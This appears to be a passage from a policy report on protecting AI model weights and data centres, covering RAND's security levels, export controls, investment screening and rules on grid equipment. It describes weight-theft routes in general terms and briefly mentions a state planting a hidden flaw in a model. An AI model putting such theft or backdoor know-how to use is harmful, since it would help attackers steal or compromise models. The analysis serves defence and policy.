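None of these measures specifies how secure a site has to be. The usual scale for AI comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which defines five security levels by the attacker that a system should be able to stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | A measure added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and anyone making crude, untargeted attacks | Multifactor login |
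| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, in guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and disloyal employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading states, which can run over 100 a year | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection |

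The SL5 measure in the table comes from *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft by a non-profit task force that includes security staff from AI companies. The draft describes the SL5 attacker as roughly 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion.

To build the scale, the RAND team interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. With the experts' help, they rated how feasible each method was for each type of attacker, from 1 to 5. Each defence belongs to the lowest level whose attacker could use the method it blocks. Some methods are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable gives an outsider full control of a computer.

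The experts largely agreed about amateurs and criminals but disagreed much more about states, whose best operations rarely become public. The upper levels therefore rest on weaker evidence, and RAND thinks the assessments may well underestimate the threat.

The SL4 limit on outgoing data shows how a level can depend on what a site is doing:

time to copy a model = size of its weights ÷ speed at which data can leave

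RAND estimates that frontier models are terabytes in size. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and the hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second, a thief using the whole connection would need about 23 days, long enough that someone should notice. Site B could work within that limit while training. But to serve 10 million users at once, each receiving 20 word fragments a second at about 4 bytes each, it would have to send out 800 megabytes a second, and the same theft could take 42 minutes.

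The conflict is sharper at SL5. Thiergart and colleagues would allow training and internal use on the protected network but no outside connection, so Site B could not serve the public from it. They would keep machines that hold the weights in isolated "weight enclaves", each within a single facility, and make large transfers between enclaves on encrypted disks. Developers might have to stop training one model across several campuses, which Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge as an open problem.

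Developers choose these levels in voluntary safety policies, usually according to what a model can do. No law assigns them to data centres. Model capability is a much better guide than megawatts for Site D, the drug company's 8 MW cluster, because a dangerous biology model would need strong protection even at a small site.

Protecting a building also does not protect what people know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the scale to research methods, which may be spread across code, documents and researchers' memories. An employee can pass on some of these methods in a brief conversation outside any data centre.

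### How far the industry is from the top level

In his 2025 essay, Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a determined attack by a highly capable state. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3. If that is right, they are two levels below the top and one level below what is needed to stop capable states' routine operations, so such a state might not need its best people to steal Site B's model.

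Even an SL3 rating may be generous. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Around the same time Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. The commentary doesn't report that anyone copied model weights, so these incidents show failures of access control and housekeeping but don't prove that a thief could have taken the model. It also reports that Anthropic has adopted some SL4 measures, including limits on outgoing data, though the company enforces them in the network instead of in hardware.

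Neither judgement is an audit. Both come from people arguing for stronger security, and outsiders can't inspect the companies' defences to check.

Some of the security gap is in the chips. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the features that isolate memory on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's central processor, and chipmakers' commercial security designs don't cover physical attacks on the chip. Redesigning hardware takes years. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

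Nevo doubts that companies will pay for this level of security on their own. A developer bears only part of the harm if a foreign state plants a hidden flaw in its model, and it falls behind rivals if it alone accepts the delays. He proposes that the government start with small secure sites that run models but don't train them. In an emergency, these sites could also hold a model found to be dangerous after training. Full-scale SL5 data centres would follow, owned by the government and costing tens of billions of dollars.

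### Approved data centres abroad

Access controls begin with the chips. A buyer in a country subject to American export licensing may have to apply for a licence for each order, which is slow for a company filling a large data hall. Under the validated end-user programme, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) instead vets a company once and then lets suppliers ship approved goods to named sites without a separate licence each time.

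BIS extended the programme to data centres in October 2024. Applicants had to disclose their owners, customers, equipment and security arrangements, accept inspections and report regularly. Their governments might also have to give assurances. Officials from several departments then decided on each application. The label therefore depended on who ran the site and how they ran it, while the chips' performance determined only whether anyone needed permission.

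The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 replaced this version with two others tied to its quotas. BIS has since rescinded the rule, so operators have to check the amended regulations to see which versions data centres can still use. Ordinary licences are still available. In November 2025, for example, the Commerce Department let G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions.

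BIS can also withdraw validated status, as it did in 2025 for the Chinese factories of the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix. A cloud company that lost this status would keep the chips it had but could struggle to replace them, so customers who rely on its data centre would have reason to ask how secure its approval is.

### Training models for an army

Some American rules depend on what the buyer intends to do with the chips. On 13 May 2025, the day it announced it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, BIS issued guidance on AI training. BIS warned that suppliers may need a licence if they know that someone will use the chips to train a model for a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Americans who help with the training may need a licence too, even if they ship nothing.

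The guidance interprets existing law, so it created no new category of data centre. It matters mainly for what counts as knowing about misuse. PYMNTS's *National Security Concerns Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Development* (2026), summarising an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that officials increasingly rely on whether a company was aware of a "high probability" of misuse. A customer's signed promise may not be enough if the surrounding facts look suspicious.

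One warning sign is that a site lacks the power or cooling to run the chips it has ordered. If a 3 MW building in Malaysia ordered 4,000 H100s, which need about 5.6 MW, the supplier should ask where the chips it couldn't power were going. A site's power capacity is useful for spotting implausible orders, though it is a poor guide to the site's importance.

Suppose the drug company at Site D agreed to train a biology model for a Shanghai laboratory that worked on biological weapons. If the company's staff knew about the weapons work, training the model on even a single rack of chips could break the law. If the laboratory had convinced them it was working on vaccines, the rule might not stop the training.

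### Customers who rent from a distance

Export law has traditionally regulated goods. BIS long took the view that renting out computing power was not in itself an export, so a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it could not have bought. Congress has considered closing this gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clear authority over remote use of controlled technology. The House passed a version in January 2026. In June, PYMNTS reported that proposals for wider powers over remote access were still pending in Congress.

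BIS's November 2026 rule requires a licence to ship chips to sites that will provide a Chinese company with the equivalent of more than about 750 H100s. Because the licence applies to shipments, the rule most affects sites that are still buying chips.

Enforcing the threshold also depends on knowing who the customers are. A Chinese developer that wanted 1,500 H100s could open three accounts through companies in different countries and rent 500 on each. Every account would look harmless unless the provider traced its ownership.

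In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and their owners, and to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could assist cyberattacks. These duties would have depended on the customer's nationality and the service, so they would have applied equally to an 8 MW site and an 800 MW one. No final rule appears to have followed. Operators still have a less definite duty to investigate, and WilmerHale advises them to run know-your-customer and end-use checks on tenants and cloud customers, following the warning signs that BIS has published.

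The argument for mandatory customer checks is that careful providers now lose impatient customers to careless ones. But a determined state can supply false papers, and small foreign customers may move to providers outside the United States. Applying the checks only above, say, 100 H100s would spare most customers, although catching someone who rents in small batches would still require linking accounts.

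### Who may buy the site

A foreign state could also gain access by investing. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments, reviews foreign takeovers and some smaller stakes. It looks especially closely at companies with critical technology, certain infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A data centre can also come under review because of its location. WilmerHale tells developers to check for listed military installations, ports and submarine cable landing points nearby.

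In May 2024, President Biden ordered MineOne, a Chinese-owned cryptocurrency company, to sell land within a mile of an air force base in Wyoming that controls nuclear missiles. MineOne had filled the site with specialised computers. The site's location decided the case, because what equipment there might be able to observe mattered much more than what the computers calculated.

Britain screens investment under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. Anyone who acquires more than 25% of a company in one of 17 sensitive areas has to tell the government and wait for approval, and a deal completed without approval is void. One of these areas is "data infrastructure", which the present regulations define largely by customer, covering companies whose infrastructure serves listed public bodies. Ministers can also review other deals that worry them.

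In July 2025 the government proposed widening the definition to cover companies that run data centres for outside customers, whether or not those customers include the public sector. This would bring the investment rules closer to the 2024 critical infrastructure designation. The definition would then cover a landlord like Site A's without anyone having to examine its tenants' contracts. The existing definition applies until the regulations needed to change it take effect.

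Site B would fall outside both versions, because its developer works only for itself. The separate AI area covers only certain uses, including cybersecurity and the tracking of people or objects, so the company might be covered if its model is good at finding software flaws. Site D's owner might qualify under synthetic biology, though that area exempts some medical work. A buyer would therefore have to examine the models, rather than the buildings, to tell whether either area applies.

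The US Justice Department's Data Security Program could apply to Site D, although its cluster is too small for most infrastructure laws. The program restricts deals that would give China and five other countries, or people linked to them, access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data. For human genomes, the threshold is data on more than 100 people. If the drug company trained on its own patients' genomes, hiring a Chinese-owned maintenance firm with access to the servers could break the rules. Training on published gene sequences would generally not raise this problem.

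### Foreign-made grid equipment

The newest American control concerns equipment between the power station and the data centre. On 26 August 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14421, which some early law-firm notes number 14420. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), cites data centres and AI among the reasons an attack on the grid would now do more damage.

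The order bans a purchase or installation of foreign-made equipment only if the energy secretary finds that two conditions hold:

1. The equipment, or a critical part, program or service that goes with it, comes from someone under the control or jurisdiction of a "Covered Foreign Entity". This includes countries under an American arms embargo, such as China.
2. The deal poses an undue risk of sabotage or supply disruption, or another unacceptable risk to national security.

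The secretary can also make owners isolate or replace equipment they already have, after considering whether secure substitutes exist and whether the power would stay on.

A data centre's size affects whether the order applies to it, because the "bulk-power system" includes transmission lines of 69,000 volts or more and excludes local distribution. If Site B were in the United States, it would probably connect at a transmission voltage through a large substation, so the order could cover its transformers and circuit breakers. Site D would probably take its 8 MW from the local distribution network, which the order does not cover.

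It is less clear whether the restrictions cover equipment on a data centre's own site. The list includes batteries, backup generators and "uninterruptible power supply systems supporting critical infrastructure", all of which data centres buy in bulk. But the definition starts with items used in bulk-power substations, control rooms and power stations, and a server hall is none of these. If the Energy Department reads the list broadly, critical infrastructure status, which usually brings help, would restrict what an operator can buy.

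The law firm McGuireWoods (2026) advises companies to check where major equipment was made and who owns the supplier before committing to a deal. This is difficult because the ban can apply to anything begun after 26 August, but the rules naming the countries and equipment are due by 24 December. The department asked for comments by 9 October, according to Mayer Brown's *Department Of Energy Issues Request For Information* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects the order to create significant uncertainty for data centre developers trying to build quickly.

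*Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* (Trabish, 2026) reports that industry groups support the order's aim but object that it sorts equipment by country of origin instead of by what it can do. They have a point, since a plain steel-and-copper transformer gives a hacker much less to exploit than an inverter that accepts remote updates. The order allows for this difference, because the secretary must find a risk and may approve particular products in advance. Officials may still rely on country of origin when they use that discretion, because it is easier to check than millions of lines of code.

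### Strict under one law, invisible to another

Infrastructure laws cover sites whose failure would hurt many people, identified by their power or customers. Export rules are meant to deny access to chips that a rival could use. These approaches can produce very different results for sites filled with the same H100 chips, such as Site B in England, run by an American developer, and Site D in Singapore, run by a Swiss drug company.

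Site B has 38 times as many chips as Site D but would face looser export controls. Its 214,000 chips would generally need no American licence, because Britain is not among the countries for which one is required. Site D's 5,700 chips would generally need one, because BIS added Singapore to its list in November. Under the British bill, Ofcom would supervise Site B's security. Site D, at 8 MW, would fall below the 10 MW threshold for Singapore's resilience licence, so nobody would check its flood defences.

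| Event | Ofcom, at Site B | Singapore's resilience regulator, at Site D | US export officials, at either |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fire stops the site for a month | Concerned | No role | Not concerned |
| 500 chips disappear | Concerned if systems are affected | No role | Very concerned, in case they reach China |
| A Chinese company rents most of the chips | No role | No role | Very concerned |
| A thief copies a model and leaves no other trace | Perhaps concerned | No role | Little basis to act |

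Most of these differences are sensible. A fire at Site D would cost the drug company money and delay its research, but the loss would be the company's own, so the government doesn't need to license the site. Ofcom would also gain little from counting chips.

None of the regimes covers model theft, the event in the last row. This gap is harder to justify, because a stolen model could do more harm than the other three events. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of the largest unpublished models, but it never took effect, and thieves would have ignored the requirement.

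Export licence conditions partly fill the gap. A foreign data centre that wants American chips may have to prove that its building and network are secure, so the American government can insist on good security in Abu Dhabi. Site B's developer would face no such condition if it built the same campus in Ohio, because it would need no export licence there. To require SL4 protection at home, the American government would have to use a contract, a grant or a new law. Britain could ask for SL4 in exchange for early grid access, since the Data Centre Covenant already has a security test, though the test sets no RAND level.

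### What the controls cost

Overlapping rules cost money even when each one is reasonable. Project Finance's *Trump Bans More Power Equipment* lists the rules a US energy project now has to reconcile, including limits on foreign suppliers, several kinds of tariff, a ban on foreign inverters and reports on foreign-owned farmland. A data centre with its own power supply must also deal with CFIUS, the data rules and export checks. PYMNTS reports a proposal in Congress to double the time limit for export cases to ten years, so companies might have to keep customer records for longer than the chips last.

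Large companies can hire people to handle the extra duties. A landlord with one 3 MW building may have to pay outside lawyers, and might reasonably turn away a hospital that would bring those duties.

Security can take a lot of staff time. At SL5, the machines that hold a model's weights could run only tested and signed code, and anyone entering the most sensitive areas unescorted would need a deep background check and a colleague beside them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which strongly favours better protection, warns that proposals that ignore such burdens will lead to more inertia.

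A company may also have to report the same break-in to several regulators. If hackers disrupted Site B in England and took users' personal details, the developer might report to Ofcom under the new law and to the Information Commission under data protection law, while the police asked it to leave the servers untouched. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point where companies could file such reports once. That would remove some duplicate forms, but each regulator would still ask its own questions.

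Some labels work only if they are public. Suppliers need to know which foreign sites have validated status, so the American export regulations list the approved companies and the places where they may receive goods. In the Gulf, where Iran has bombed data centres and threatened American companies by name, such an entry could help an attacker choose a target. CFIUS reviews, by contrast, are confidential.

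A public list would endanger some sites more than others. Anyone with satellite images can find Site B, so listing it would reveal little except that officials also think it matters. Site A looks like any other small commercial building, so listing its address and the fact that it holds hospital records would give an attacker information that is otherwise hard to find.
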